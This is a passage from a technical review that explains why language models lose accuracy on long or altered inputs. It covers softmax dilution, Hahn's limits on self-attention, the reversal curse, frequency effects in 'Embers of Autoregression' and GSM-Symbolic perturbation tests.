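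Other methods rescale the distances that RoPE encodes. Dividing all position numbers by 1.5, for example, gives two tokens 3,000 positions apart the rotation for a distance of 2,000. This weakens any penalty for distance but also makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. A version by Zhang and colleagues, also from 2024, uses different scales in different parts of the network, so that some parts can keep the original distances.

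Making attention weaker or stronger throughout the network is less promising. Under Herasimchyk and colleagues' theory, weaker attention always shifts influence from the beginning towards the end, which replaces one bias with another. In their experiment, the measured changes were also small, and 6% to 17% of the models' top predictions changed. Salvatore and colleagues disrupted attention sinks, which removed the U shape in the GPT-2 models' recall but lowered recall across the whole list.

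Developers could also try to train models so that all positions have equal influence. Huan and Yuan proposed several penalties for this and tested them in simulations with 48 positions. Each penalty controlled the quantity it was designed to control, but some did not reliably reduce the gap in influence between the middle and the ends. Equal influence would not be a sensible goal for ordinary text, for the reason given above.

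The tree attention that Liu, Go and colleagues used for answer options could be a stricter solution when the input is a set of separate documents whose order has no meaning. The model would give the same answer whatever the order of the documents, but it might be less accurate on questions that require combining facts from several of them. The method can't help with a single continuous text, such as a novel or a contract, because the order of the passages is part of the meaning.

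Users who can't access the model's internals can rearrange its input instead. They can use a search program to rank documents by relevance, then put the most relevant ones where the model uses them most reliably. The results depend on how accurate the ranking is, and the best position depends on the model. For a model with a U-shaped curve, the start and the end of the input both work well, but for many of the models in *HELMET*, the end was better.

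## How a single detail loses influence as the input grows

A fact shares the model's attention with the rest of the input, even in a position that the model uses well, such as either end of a U-shaped accuracy curve. Attention weights add up to one, so every extra token reduces the weight left for the others.

### Softmax dilution

Suppose only one of n tokens is relevant to the current prediction. Its attention score is 10, and every other token scores 0. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,026 and e⁰ is 1, softmax gives the relevant token a weight of

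e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + n − 1)

To keep a fixed weight w, the token needs a larger lead as the input grows. Replacing 10 with a general gap g and solving for it gives

g = ln(n − 1) + ln(w/(1 − w))

The first term grows by about 2.3 whenever the input becomes ten times as long, while the second doesn't depend on the input's length.

| Tokens in the input | Weight with a gap of 10 | Gap needed for half the weight | Gap needed for 90% of the weight |
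|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 13.8 | 16.0 |

Real text can be harder than this example because a long document often contains other tokens that resemble the relevant one. An irrelevant token with a score of 10 gets as much weight as the relevant token. However, a small weight on the relevant token doesn't always lead to an error, because later layers can still detect and amplify its contribution if the irrelevant tokens add little to the average.

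A network could avoid dilution if its score gaps kept growing with the length of the input. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that an ordinary transformer with fixed weights can't do this indefinitely. A tokeniser's list is finite, so the input vectors can take only finitely many values. Attention computes weighted averages, which can't be more extreme than the vectors that go into them. The other parts of each layer are continuous functions, which keep a limited range of inputs within a limited range of outputs. Queries and keys therefore stay within fixed limits however long the text is, and so do their scores. (RoPE doesn't change this, because rotating a vector leaves its length the same.)

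If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by δ, every attention weight over an input of n tokens is between e^(−δ)/n and e^δ/n, so all the weights approach zero as n grows. The proof assumes that each position can attend to the whole input and that softmax has a temperature above zero. The temperature divides the scores before softmax, and at zero all the weight would go to the highest score.

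How soon dilution becomes unavoidable depends on δ, the gap between the highest and lowest scores in an attention head. Veličković and colleagues measured this gap in two small Gemma models running on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 in the 7-billion-parameter one. With a gap of 5.7, no token in a 4,000-token input can get more than about 7% of the attention weight.

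The largest gaps were 14.8 and 32.7. With a gap of 14.8, one token can have up to 72% of the weight even among a million tokens. With a gap of 32.7, dilution would force the weight below half only if the input had more than 100 trillion tokens. So the theorem doesn't show that the most selective heads must fail at the lengths people use. They could still fail in practice, because a large gap may come from one unusually low score rather than one high score.

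Veličković and colleagues also trained a small network with a single attention head to find the largest item in a set and report one of its features. The training sets had at most 16 items. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16 items, 89.7% on 128, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384. The attention weights became more even as the sets grew.

In large sets, the wrong item sometimes got the highest score, so dilution was not the only problem. Lowering the temperature gives more weight to the highest scores. Doing this when attention was widely spread raised accuracy to only 57.7% with 1,024 items and 14.0% with 16,384 items. Either the correction was too weak, or much of the drop in accuracy came from wrong items getting high scores.

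### The effect of changing one symbol

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, had already shown that changing one token other than the last changes the network's output vector at the final position by at most a constant divided by the input length n. The constant depends on the network's weights.

The proof follows the change from layer to layer. At first, only the vector at the changed position is different. With bounded scores, every other position gives it a weight of order 1/n, so the other vectors change by order 1/n in the next layer. In later layers, each of these positions averages many vectors that changed by order 1/n and one that changed a lot but still has a weight of order 1/n, so the result also changes by order 1/n. More layers make the constant larger, but the number of layers doesn't grow with the input.

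This limit makes parity difficult. The task is to determine whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, so changing any symbol reverses the correct answer. When two long strings differ in one symbol, their final vectors are almost identical, but the network must give opposite answers. If small changes in the final vector can cause only small changes in the output, the probability of each answer approaches 50% as the strings get longer.

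Hahn notes that parity also arises in language through repeated negation. Adding "it is not true that" to a statement reverses its truth value, however many negations are already there, so a robust model has to respond to each one. A recurrent network can do this by storing one bit and flipping it at every negation, so the effect of each negation need not weaken as the text gets longer.

Hahn's result is about very long inputs. For any maximum length, a large enough transformer can compute parity perfectly up to that length, though a higher maximum requires more layers, more heads or larger weights. Hahn therefore warns that the result is not conclusive evidence of practical limitations.

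The limit also restricts confidence more than accuracy. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) describes a network that reports whether a string starts with a 1. It gives the first symbol the same kind of weight as in the table above. With a gap of 10 and a string that does start with a 1, the probability of the correct answer falls from about 62% at 1,000 tokens to 50.3% at a million, but the more probable answer is always correct.

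Chiang and Cholak built a similar network for parity, with two attention layers:

1. The first layer attends equally to all positions, which gives the share of ones, k/n.
2. The network uses this share to mark position k.
3. One head in the second layer favours odd positions and another favours even ones. The difference between their outputs shows whether k is odd.

When n is even, the final score is 2 tanh(c)/n² for an odd number of ones and −2 tanh(c)/n² for an even number, where c is a positive constant. With n = 1,000 and c = 1, the probability of the correct answer is less than a millionth above one half. The network still classified every test string of up to 1,000 symbols correctly.

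Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, can make such a network confident as well. It rescales each vector to a fixed spread, so it can turn the pair (0.000001, −0.000001) into (1, −1). Hahn's proof doesn't cover this step, because it assumes that a tiny change in a vector can't become arbitrarily large. In practice, developers add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. This limits the amplification, so the network's confidence falls again as strings get longer.

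A network that can compute parity may still be very hard to find by training. Chiang and Cholak report that transformers failed to learn parity in practice. A likely reason is that a partial solution is no more accurate than guessing. On a string of 1,000 random bits, a network that uses only 999 of them is right half the time.

Transformers did learn to report the first symbol, but they could have trouble with strings longer than those in training. Chiang and Cholak solved this by multiplying the attention scores by ln n. A gap of g then becomes g ln n, and since e^(g ln n) equals nᵍ, the weight of the relevant token is

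nᵍ/(nᵍ + n − 1)

As n grows, this approaches 1 if g is above 1 and 0 if g is below 1. The multiplier has no upper limit, so the theorem of Veličković and colleagues doesn't apply. The same change helped machine translation models handle sentences longer than those in training.

The theorem also doesn't apply when a model attends only to a limited number of nearby tokens, but this makes distant facts harder to reach. Differential attention subtracts one set of attention weights from another to cancel out irrelevant tokens, but *SEMA* (2025) argues that the resulting weights become diluted too.

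### Different inputs with almost the same final vector

Two different inputs sometimes produce nearly the same vector at the final position. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) calls this representational collapse and uses it to help explain why language models fail at simple copying and counting tasks.

If a prompt repeats "yes" k times and ends with a question mark, "yes" makes up k/(k + 1) of the average at the final position under uniform attention. Adding another copy raises this share from 0.9091 to 0.9167 when there are ten copies, but only from 0.999001 to 0.999002 when there are 1,000. Exact arithmetic would preserve the difference, but models often use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. After rounding, the averages for 1,000 and 1,001 copies are identical. Later layers can then distinguish the prompts only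 if they receive information about length another way, such as from the positional encoding.

Collapse doesn't explain every counting error. In the list-counting tests, probes could usually recover the correct count from models that gave the wrong one, so the final vectors had not become indistinguishable.

Barbero and colleagues also describe over-squashing, which means that a vector of fixed size has to hold too much information and some of it gets lost. As Lee explains, researchers measure this by the response to a small change elsewhere in the input, much as Chowdhury measured influence. For causal transformers, Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, derive an upper limit on this response. For r layers it is

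Cʳ × [(I + A₁)(I + A₂) … (I + Aᵣ)]

where C is a constant, each A is a layer's attention matrix, and the relevant entry of the product is the one for the two positions. As in the four-token example, I represents the residual connections.

The final position can give an irrelevant token little weight, but it can't separate what that token has already added to other vectors. Lee and Clark argue that redundant information can build up this way and crowd out useful details. They reduce attention to tokens that closely match the vector just before the current one, and report better language modelling and retrieval. The limit doesn't show how much real models lose, because Cʳ can make it much larger than the actual response.

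These results are compatible with the format experiments, in which changing a separator could move accuracy by tens of points. Hahn's limit excludes the last token, whose vector reaches the output through the residual connections however long the prompt is. It also covers only one changed token, while a new format can change separators throughout the prompt. A model's output can therefore change too much when a dash replaces the colon after "Answer", and too little when someone adds "not" to a sentence fifty pages earlier.

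### Longer prompts with the same evidence

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested how much input length affects performance when the evidence stays the same, in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put all the information needed for a task at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with unrelated essays in between. The tasks were adding three of 50 listed variables, school mathematics (GSM8K), MMLU questions and programming (HumanEval).

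Researchers asked two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to recite the evidence and the question word for word, in a separate request from the one to solve the problem. On MMLU, Llama recited 97% of the problems exactly, both in the original prompts and with 30,000 tokens of essays added, but its accuracy on the same problems fell by 24.2 points with the essays.

Du and colleagues then repeated the tests with less distracting filler. In one version, they replaced the essays with spaces. In another, they put the spaces before the evidence, so that the evidence and question stayed together. In a third, they masked the filler, so that no position could attend to it. The table gives the change in Llama's accuracy, in percentage points, with about 30,000 tokens of filler:

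| Task | Accuracy without filler | Essays between | Spaces between | Spaces before the evidence | Masked filler between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | about 96% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −20.0 | −50.0 |
| GSM8K | about 87% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −7.1 | −19.6 |
| MMLU | about 63% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −19.4 | −21.1 |
| HumanEval | about 57% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −18.3 | −50.0 |

Du and colleagues summarise the losses as 13.9% to 85%, although some in their table are smaller. Retrieval wasn't always perfect. Mistral's rate of exact recitation on MMLU fell by 28.9 points at the longest input length.

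Even if a model can recite the evidence, it may not have used it when answering. Reciting takes many passes through the network, and each pass only has to find the next token to copy. To add three variables, the model has to select and combine several facts. Since the recitation was a separate request, the model could miss a fact when answering and still recite it when asked.

The masked version is the most informative because it rules out dilution. Masked tokens get no attention weight, so the model divides its attention among the same tokens as in the short prompt. Only the position numbers differ, so the loss must come from the gap of up to 30,000 positions between the evidence and the question.

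RoPE makes attention scores depend on distance, and Du and colleagues connect the loss to the distances that occur in training. Masking the filler also leaves an unusually large jump in position numbers, which may be why it hurt Llama's performance more than replacing it with spaces did on some tasks. If so, the test itself causes part of this loss.

When the spaces come before the evidence, the distance between the evidence and the question doesn't change, so distance can't explain the losses of 7 to 20 points. Dilution could, since 30,000 spaces can draw attention away from the evidence. But training text rarely contains so many spaces in a row, so the unfamiliar input is another possible cause.

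The commercial models were generally much steadier. With 30,000 spaces between evidence and question, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K and at most 3.1 on the other tasks. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K and lost at most 3.9 on the others. But a Claude Sonnet model fell by 67.6 points on MMLU, to 14.6%. That is below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing, so the filler may have disrupted the form of its answers rather than its knowledge. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the size of their losses is weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform.

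Du and colleagues also tried having the model recite the evidence and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. This raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7% when the original prompt contained 26,250 tokens of filler. Recitation also raised accuracy without filler, from 70.6% to 76.2%, so shortening the prompt doesn't explain the whole gain. GPT-4o improved by at most 4 points on two document tasks. The method depends on the model reciting the right passages, because the model can't use anything it leaves out.

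### Longer collections of documents

The more recent *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) used templates to generate documents from a database, so the correct answers were known in advance. Some questions could be answered from one document, and others required combining several. A third group asked about people or details that were not in the documents, so the model had to recognise that no answer existed.

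The study tested 26 open models at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median loss in accuracy at the longer length was 10.4 points, and losses ranged from 3.2 points for GLM 4.7 to 28.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. Every model got worse except Llama 3.2 1B, which rose from 24.8% to 28.6%. Roig attributes this rise to noise, since the model did badly at both lengths.

Eleven models also took the test with 200,000 tokens, and three of them illustrate how much the results varied:

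| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 93.9% | 87.9% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B-A3B | 77.2% | 63.4% | 56.4% |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3% | 85.8% | 37.7% |

Roig suggests that a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the network's weights for each token, may have helped Qwen3 Next. But the accuracy of Qwen3 Coder 30B-A3B, which also has this design and uses a similar number of weights per token, fell by almost twice as much.

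Dilution alone probably doesn't explain GLM 4.6's collapse. If the score gap stays the same, going from 128,000 to 200,000 tokens can reduce a token's attention weight by at most 36%. That could reverse answers that were already close, but it seems more likely that the model has trouble handling such long inputs at all. On questions about missing information, where there was no relevant fact whose weight could shrink, the model invented answers 71.6% of the time at 200,000 tokens, compared with 13.8% at 128,000.

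Unlike Du and colleagues, Roig increased the number of documents along with the length, so some questions also became harder because they required counting or adding up facts from more documents. For Qwen3 Coder 480B-A35B, accuracy fell from 93.1% at 32,000 tokens to 60.7% at 200,000 on questions that combined documents, and from 92.9% to 81.7% on questions about a single document. The single-document drop is a better measure of the effect of length, although the added documents can still contain similar names or facts that mislead the model.

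The study shows that many recent open models still lose accuracy in long inputs, but it doesn't cover closed commercial models. It also doesn't measure attention weights, so it can't show how much of the loss is due to dilution.

### From diluted attention to wrong answers

When Veličković and colleagues asked Gemma 2B, a trained language model, for the largest number in lists of different lengths, attention in the heads of its first layer became more spread out as the lists grew. The proof and this measurement establish that dilution happens, but it is still a conjecture that dilution causes many of the errors large models make with long documents.

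In the closest test so far, Veličković and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B on 30 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting numbers and finding paths through a network. They used either ordinary softmax or a version that changes how selective attention is by adapting its temperature to how widely attention is spread. The adaptive version did better on nearly all the tasks, including at sizes beyond those in training. This is evidence that more selective attention helps, but the two models also learned different weights during fine-tuning, so the gain may not come only from less dilution in long inputs.

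Researchers could test this more directly without changing the model's parameters. In the prompts with spaces before the evidence, they could raise the evidence tokens' attention scores until those tokens received as much attention weight as in the short prompt. The accuracy this restored would show how much of the drop came from dilution.

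## Reliance on frequent patterns in the training text

A small detail can also fail to change a model's answer when the prompt is short. If one answer is much more common than another in the training text, a model may give the common one even when the prompt clearly calls for the rare one.

### Why shortcuts go uncorrected

Next-token training reduces −log p, where p is the network's probability for the actual next token. If z is that token's score before the softmax, the slope of −log p with respect to z is

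−(1 − p)

so the pressure to raise the score is strong when p is low and almost disappears as p approaches 1. How the network arrived at p makes no difference.

Suppose a maths problem mentions 12 red mugs and 8 green mugs and asks how many mugs there are. A network can get 20 by working out what the question asks or by adding up every number in the text. If all such problems in the training text use every number they mention, both methods predict the answer equally well, so their loss is the same. Adding up every number is a shortcut, a rule that relies on surface statistics and works on the training text but not on other inputs. It gives 23 instead of 20 if the problem also mentions that 3 of the mugs have a small chip.

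A few exceptions in the training text may not be enough to correct this. Suppose the shortcut gives the right token a probability of 0.99 in 999 of 1,000 problems and 0.01 in the other. The average loss is about 0.0146, and handling the exception as well as the other problems would lower it by only 0.0046. Many other changes to the weights could lower the loss more.

The next-token training objective rewards reasoning whenever reasoning predicts the text better, but it can't distinguish reasoning from a shortcut when both make the same predictions. Song and colleagues' survey of reasoning failures cites studies that blame next-token training more broadly, for putting pattern completion ahead of deliberate reasoning.

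### Probable and improbable answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is probable text, even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant. One of their tasks was decoding rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "code" becomes "pbqr".

Take the sentence "Well, if they don't code, so be it", one of their examples. "Come" would be far more likely than "code" in this place, but the cipher text rules it out. Bayes' rule shows how a model that hasn't fully learned the cipher could still choose it. The probability of a word given the cipher text is proportional to the probability of the cipher text given the word, times the probability of the word in that context. With invented numbers:

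| Word | Probability of "pbqr" given the word | Probability of the word in context | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 31% |
| come | 0.02 | 0.100 | 0.0020 | 69% |

A perfect decoder would have a zero in the second row, so the frequency of "come" would not matter. With even a little uncertainty about the letters, the more common word becomes the more probable answer. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a statistical predictor should behave as if it did this calculation, not that models actually carry it out.

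"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-4 on sentences at three levels of probability. The most probable were 100 original sentences from a news site. The middle level had some words replaced with unlikely but grammatical ones of the same length, and the lowest level also had its words shuffled. When the sentences were written in a simple cipher, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the most probable and 13% of the least probable. When it had to put the words of a reversed sentence back in order, it succeeded on 97% of the most probable and 53% of the least probable.

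In a more targeted test, McCoy and colleagues replaced one word in each news sentence with a similar but unlikely one, such as "come" with "code". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the likely word more often than the correct, unlikely one. Given a question about whether people were building "a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 wrote "own". This result is more informative than a drop in accuracy, because the theory predicted which wrong answer the models would give.

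The frequency of the task also mattered. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences encoded with a shift of one letter and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in web text, and GPT-4 scored below 3% on all 22 others. A shift of two is hardly more difficult than a shift of three, so difficulty can't explain the gap. Tokenisation hiding the letters doesn't seem to be the problem either, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words correctly.

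GPT-4 also sorted words more accurately when the order was a common one. It put words in alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time, but in reverse alphabetical order only 32% of the time. McCoy and colleagues estimate that alphabetical order is about 150 times more common in web text. Numbers serve as a control because ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often. GPT-4's accuracy on these was 82% and 80%, so reversing an order is not especially hard in itself.

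The news sentences were public, so they may have been in GPT-4's training data, and memorising them would also favour "come" over "code". This objection applies less to counting. McCoy and colleagues picked numbers that occur at least twice as often in web text as the numbers just above and below them. Models counted lists of those lengths much more accurately than lists one or two items longer or shorter, although both groups of lists had the same average length.

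A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It did far better than GPT-4 on rare tasks. Its accuracy was 100% at forming acronyms from first letters and 99.9% from second letters, where GPT-4 had managed 76% and 3%. But it still decoded 92% of the most probable cipher sentences and only 47% of the least probable. That 45-point gap is no smaller than GPT-4's 38-point gap, although o1-preview was much more accurate on both kinds of sentence.

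High accuracy can also hide an effect of frequency. When McCoy and colleagues made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1-preview again sorted more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also used far more reasoning tokens on acronyms made from the second letter of each word than on those made from the first, though it got nearly all of both right. These results are from 2024, so they don't show how large the effects are in current reasoning models.

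### Facts learned in one direction

The order in which the training text states a fact can matter even more than how often the fact appears. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 models on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. The largest model gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. For other facts, which the training text stated with the name first, accuracy was 50.0% when the model was given the name and 0.0% when it was given the description.

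In a more sensitive test on the second set of facts, the researchers gave the models the description and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training data. They found no significant difference in any of 12 fine-tuned models, and so no evidence that the models had learned the reverse even weakly.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when they gave it those parents and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not her son. A general preference for probable answers can't explain this, since "Tom Cruise" is surely the more common name in the training text. But this comparison is harder to interpret than the one with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the training text stated each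 fact in each direction, and GPT-4 may have been trained to avoid answering questions about private individuals.

The reversal curse affects facts stored in the weights during training, not facts given in the prompt. If the prompt says "A is B", models like GPT-4 can readily infer that B is A.

#### Why the gradient goes one way

When a network trains on the sentence "A is B", the causal mask prevents it from using B to predict A. The sentence therefore trains the network to predict B from A, but not A from B. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update adds information about B to the network's representation of A, without pushing the network to add information about A to its representation of B.

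In a one-layer network, training on "A is B" need not teach the model "B is A". Let Y(B, A) be the amount by which the input token A raises the score of B as an output. Training on "A is B" raises Y(B, A), but the reverse depends on a separate number, Y(A, B). Suppose there are 1,000 possible outputs and all scores start at 0. If training raises Y(B, A) to 10, the probability of B given A becomes e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 999), or about 96%, while the probability of A given B stays at one in a thousand. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhu and colleagues proved a similar result in 2024 for a simplified one-layer transformer. In their result, the probability in the trained direction approaches one, while the probability in the reverse direction never rises above chance.

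A larger network could in principle learn that facts are often reversible and store them both ways. Berglund and colleagues tried to encourage this by adding other facts in both orders to the training data, but it didn't help.

#### Training in other orders

Changing the order of the training text helps. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once as written and once with the words reversed but names kept intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. Golovneva and colleagues also point out that even trillions of tokens alone don't solve the problem, because many facts are rare.

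Another approach changes the training objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which was trained with a different objective from Llama, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. Masked diffusion models go further. They learn to restore randomly hidden tokens from the text on both sides, and they generate text by filling in a sequence of hidden tokens over several steps.

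Hiding A in "A is B" trains a masked diffusion model to predict A from B, which next-token training never does. But B then comes after the gap, whereas in the reverse question it comes before. Jeon and colleagues explain why the learning can carry over. In a one-layer model, B's contribution to the score of A is

α × Y(A, B)

where α is the attention weight that the hidden position gives B. RoPE changes α but not Y(A, B), so both arrangements use the same stored association. How well the reverse question works then depends on how much attention B gets in the new position.

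Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained one-layer models on pairs of letters that always appeared in the same order. On inputs of 10 tokens, a masked diffusion model with RoPE and a next-token model both recovered the right letter over 99% of the time in the trained order. In the reverse order, the masked diffusion model was right 43.1% of the time and the next-token model 0%. With ALiBi, whose distance penalty doesn't depend on the tokens, the masked diffusion model's reverse accuracy was 99.8%. With learned absolute positions, which change the stored association as well as the attention weight, it was 11.5%. In LLaDA, a full-sized masked diffusion model, training on facts in one order raised the probability of the correct reverse answer, but it stayed lower than in the trained order.

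He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, argue that such models still have the reversal curse. They trained LLaDA-8B on 1,513 facts of the form "A's parent is B" and then on questions with a single wording that asked for the parent. The results depended on both the direction and the wording of the test question:

| Question | Correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | B | 92.0% |
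| Whose child is A? | B | 24.5% |
| Who is B's child? | A | 46.7% |
| Whose parent is B? | A | 24.9% |

The second question asks for the same person as the first and follows the trained direction, but accuracy on it is lower than on the third question, which reverses the fact. A large part of the drop must therefore be due to wording. The reverse accuracy of 46.7% is far above the near-zero results of next-token models, although the two studies used different facts and training. Masked diffusion weakens the reversal curse considerably, but He and colleagues show that accuracy still depends on how the question about a fact is asked.

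Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested which part of the training signal matters. They used two objectives with hidden tokens, one of them for ordinary decoder-only models. On invented celebrities, accuracy on reverse questions was 86.4% with one objective and 45.0% with the other. When they never hid the name that the reverse question would ask for, accuracy fell to 0%, and the same happened on two other datasets. The model therefore has to practise predicting that name, because seeing text on both sides is not enough.

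Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the internal vectors for a fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and a linear classifier could not reliably tell a fact paired with its reverse from a fact paired with certain other facts. They conclude that training stores the two directions as separate entries, though they note that the classifier could have missed a more complex link between them. This is compatible with the shared association that Jeon and colleagues describe, which links two ways of asking for A given B. Predicting B given A still uses a separate association.

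### Changed names, numbers and clauses

Researchers have used school mathematics to test for reliance on a different kind of frequent pattern, the stock problem. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates in which a program can replace the names and numbers. Conditions on the numbers rule out impossible values, such as half a person or a negative number of apples. They generated 50 versions of each template, giving 50 test sets of 100 questions, and ran 25 models on them with eight solved examples in the prompt.

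Scores varied from set to set, although the questions required the same steps to solve. The gap between the best and worst scores was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original 100 questions was on the high side of the distribution of scores across sets. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. For GPT-4o and Llama3-8B, the average drop from the original questions was negligible.

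Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning formally, and that some of them may have seen the original questions in training.

#### What the variation can show

The gaps between sets are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a model gets any version of any question right with a probability of 80%, independently each time. The standard deviation of its score on 100 questions is

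√(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04

or 4 points. Among 50 such scores, the best and worst typically differ by about 4.5 standard deviations, or 18 points. If some templates are easier than others, the gap is somewhat smaller. Gaps of 12 to 15 points are thus about what one would expect from any solver that makes occasional mistakes, including a person who understands the problems but is careless with arithmetic. They do show that a model can get one version of a question right and another wrong, which is a real lack of robustness, but they don't show why.

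The score on the originals is similarly uncertain because it also comes from only 100 questions, so a drop of 3 or 4 points in a single model could easily be chance. The combined result of 21 out of 25 models looks much stronger. If each model were equally likely to be above or below the middle, the chance of at least 21 being above it would be about 1 in 2,200. But that calculation treats the models as independent, and they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to have slightly easier numbers than the new versions, most models would do better on them for that reason alone.

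This is plausible, because the templates allow a wider range of numbers than the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to keep the ranges similar and checked that models could still do arithmetic with numbers in those ranges, but a calculation inside a longer solution may be harder than the same calculation alone. Ni likewise treats the sensitivity to changed numbers mainly as a weakness in how models represent quantities.

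Adding clauses that require further steps lowered accuracy and increased the variation in every model. Ordinary errors at individual steps would have both effects too. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a four-step solution is right 81% of the time and an eight-step one 66%. The standard deviation of the score on 100 questions then rises from 3.9 to 4.7 points, because scores vary most when accuracy is near 50%.

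#### Irrelevant clauses

In another version, GSM-NoOp, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer, like the one about the chipped mugs. Accuracy fell substantially in all the leading models they tested, by up to 65%. Giving the models worked examples with similar irrelevant information did not fix the problem.

These results are harder to attribute to chance or to larger numbers. They are consistent with models having learned to use every number in a school problem, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that training problems contained only necessary information. But readers also expect a writer to mention things for a reason. If a question mentions that some mugs are chipped and asks how many the shop can sell, leaving out the chipped ones may be sensible. A fair test needs questions where people agree that the added clause is irrelevant.

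The tested models all date from 2024 or earlier, so their drops in accuracy can't be used as estimates for 2026 models. Ni reports that leading models now score above 95% on GSM8K, which makes the original problems too easy to separate them, but these models could still lose a lot of accuracy on altered problems. Among the tested models, GPT-4o had a negligible drop when names and numbers changed, so not all models are sensitive to those changes.

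### Sentence patterns as a sign of the subject

Models can also use grammar as a shortcut. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib and colleagues (2025) examined whether models associate a subject area with the sentence patterns common in it. They describe each pattern as a sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" both consist of an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb, so a model might answer "France" to both.

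That example can't establish the cause, because the word "Paris" already makes "France" a likely answer. The main experiment better separates the effect of the sentence pattern from that of the words. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1 to 13 billion weights on artificial data that paired particular sentence patterns with particular subjects. The models still did well when other words, even antonyms, filled the familiar pattern. But when a question about one subject used a pattern from another, accuracy fell by tens of points.

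The models thus failed both demands of robustness, keeping their answer when the meaning changed and losing it when only the sentence pattern changed. Because the researchers chose which patterns went with which subjects, the study is closer to a test of cause and effect than the format studies, which took the models' training text as given. It shows that models can learn this shortcut from suitably arranged data. Shaib and colleagues also found signs of it in GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick on ordinary instruction data, but with models trained on such varied text, it is harder to rule out that the unusual wording was just more difficult to understand.

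### Memorisation, shortcuts and difficulty

A drop in accuracy after a change to a question has at least three possible explanations. The model may have memorised the original question and its answer. It may have learned a shortcut that works on the original but not on the changed version. Or the changed version may be harder. All three would lower scores, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart.

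| Explanation | Typical wrong answer to the changed question | Most useful control |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised test item | The answer to the original question | Unpublished questions of the same difficulty |
| Shortcut | The answer that the shortcut gives | Questions that break the regularity without adding steps |
| Ordinary difficulty | Various slips, more of them as steps increase | Changed questions matched for length, steps and size of numbers |

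Suppose the mug problem originally used the numbers 12 and 8, and the new version uses 14 and 9. A model that answers 20 has probably memorised the original. If the problem also mentions 3 chipped mugs, an answer of 26 or 20 suggests a shortcut in which the model uses all the numbers, adding or subtracting the 3. Because 20 fits both explanations, the experimenter should choose numbers for which the two explanations lead to different answers. With 14 and 10, the memorised answer is 20, the correct one is 24, and using the 3 gives 27 or 21.

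GSM-Symbolic found that changing the numbers in a problem lowers accuracy more than changing the names. This could be because the models memorised the original answers, which stay correct when only the names change. But new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, which would produce the same result. Counting how often the wrong answers match the original ones would be better evidence of memorisation.

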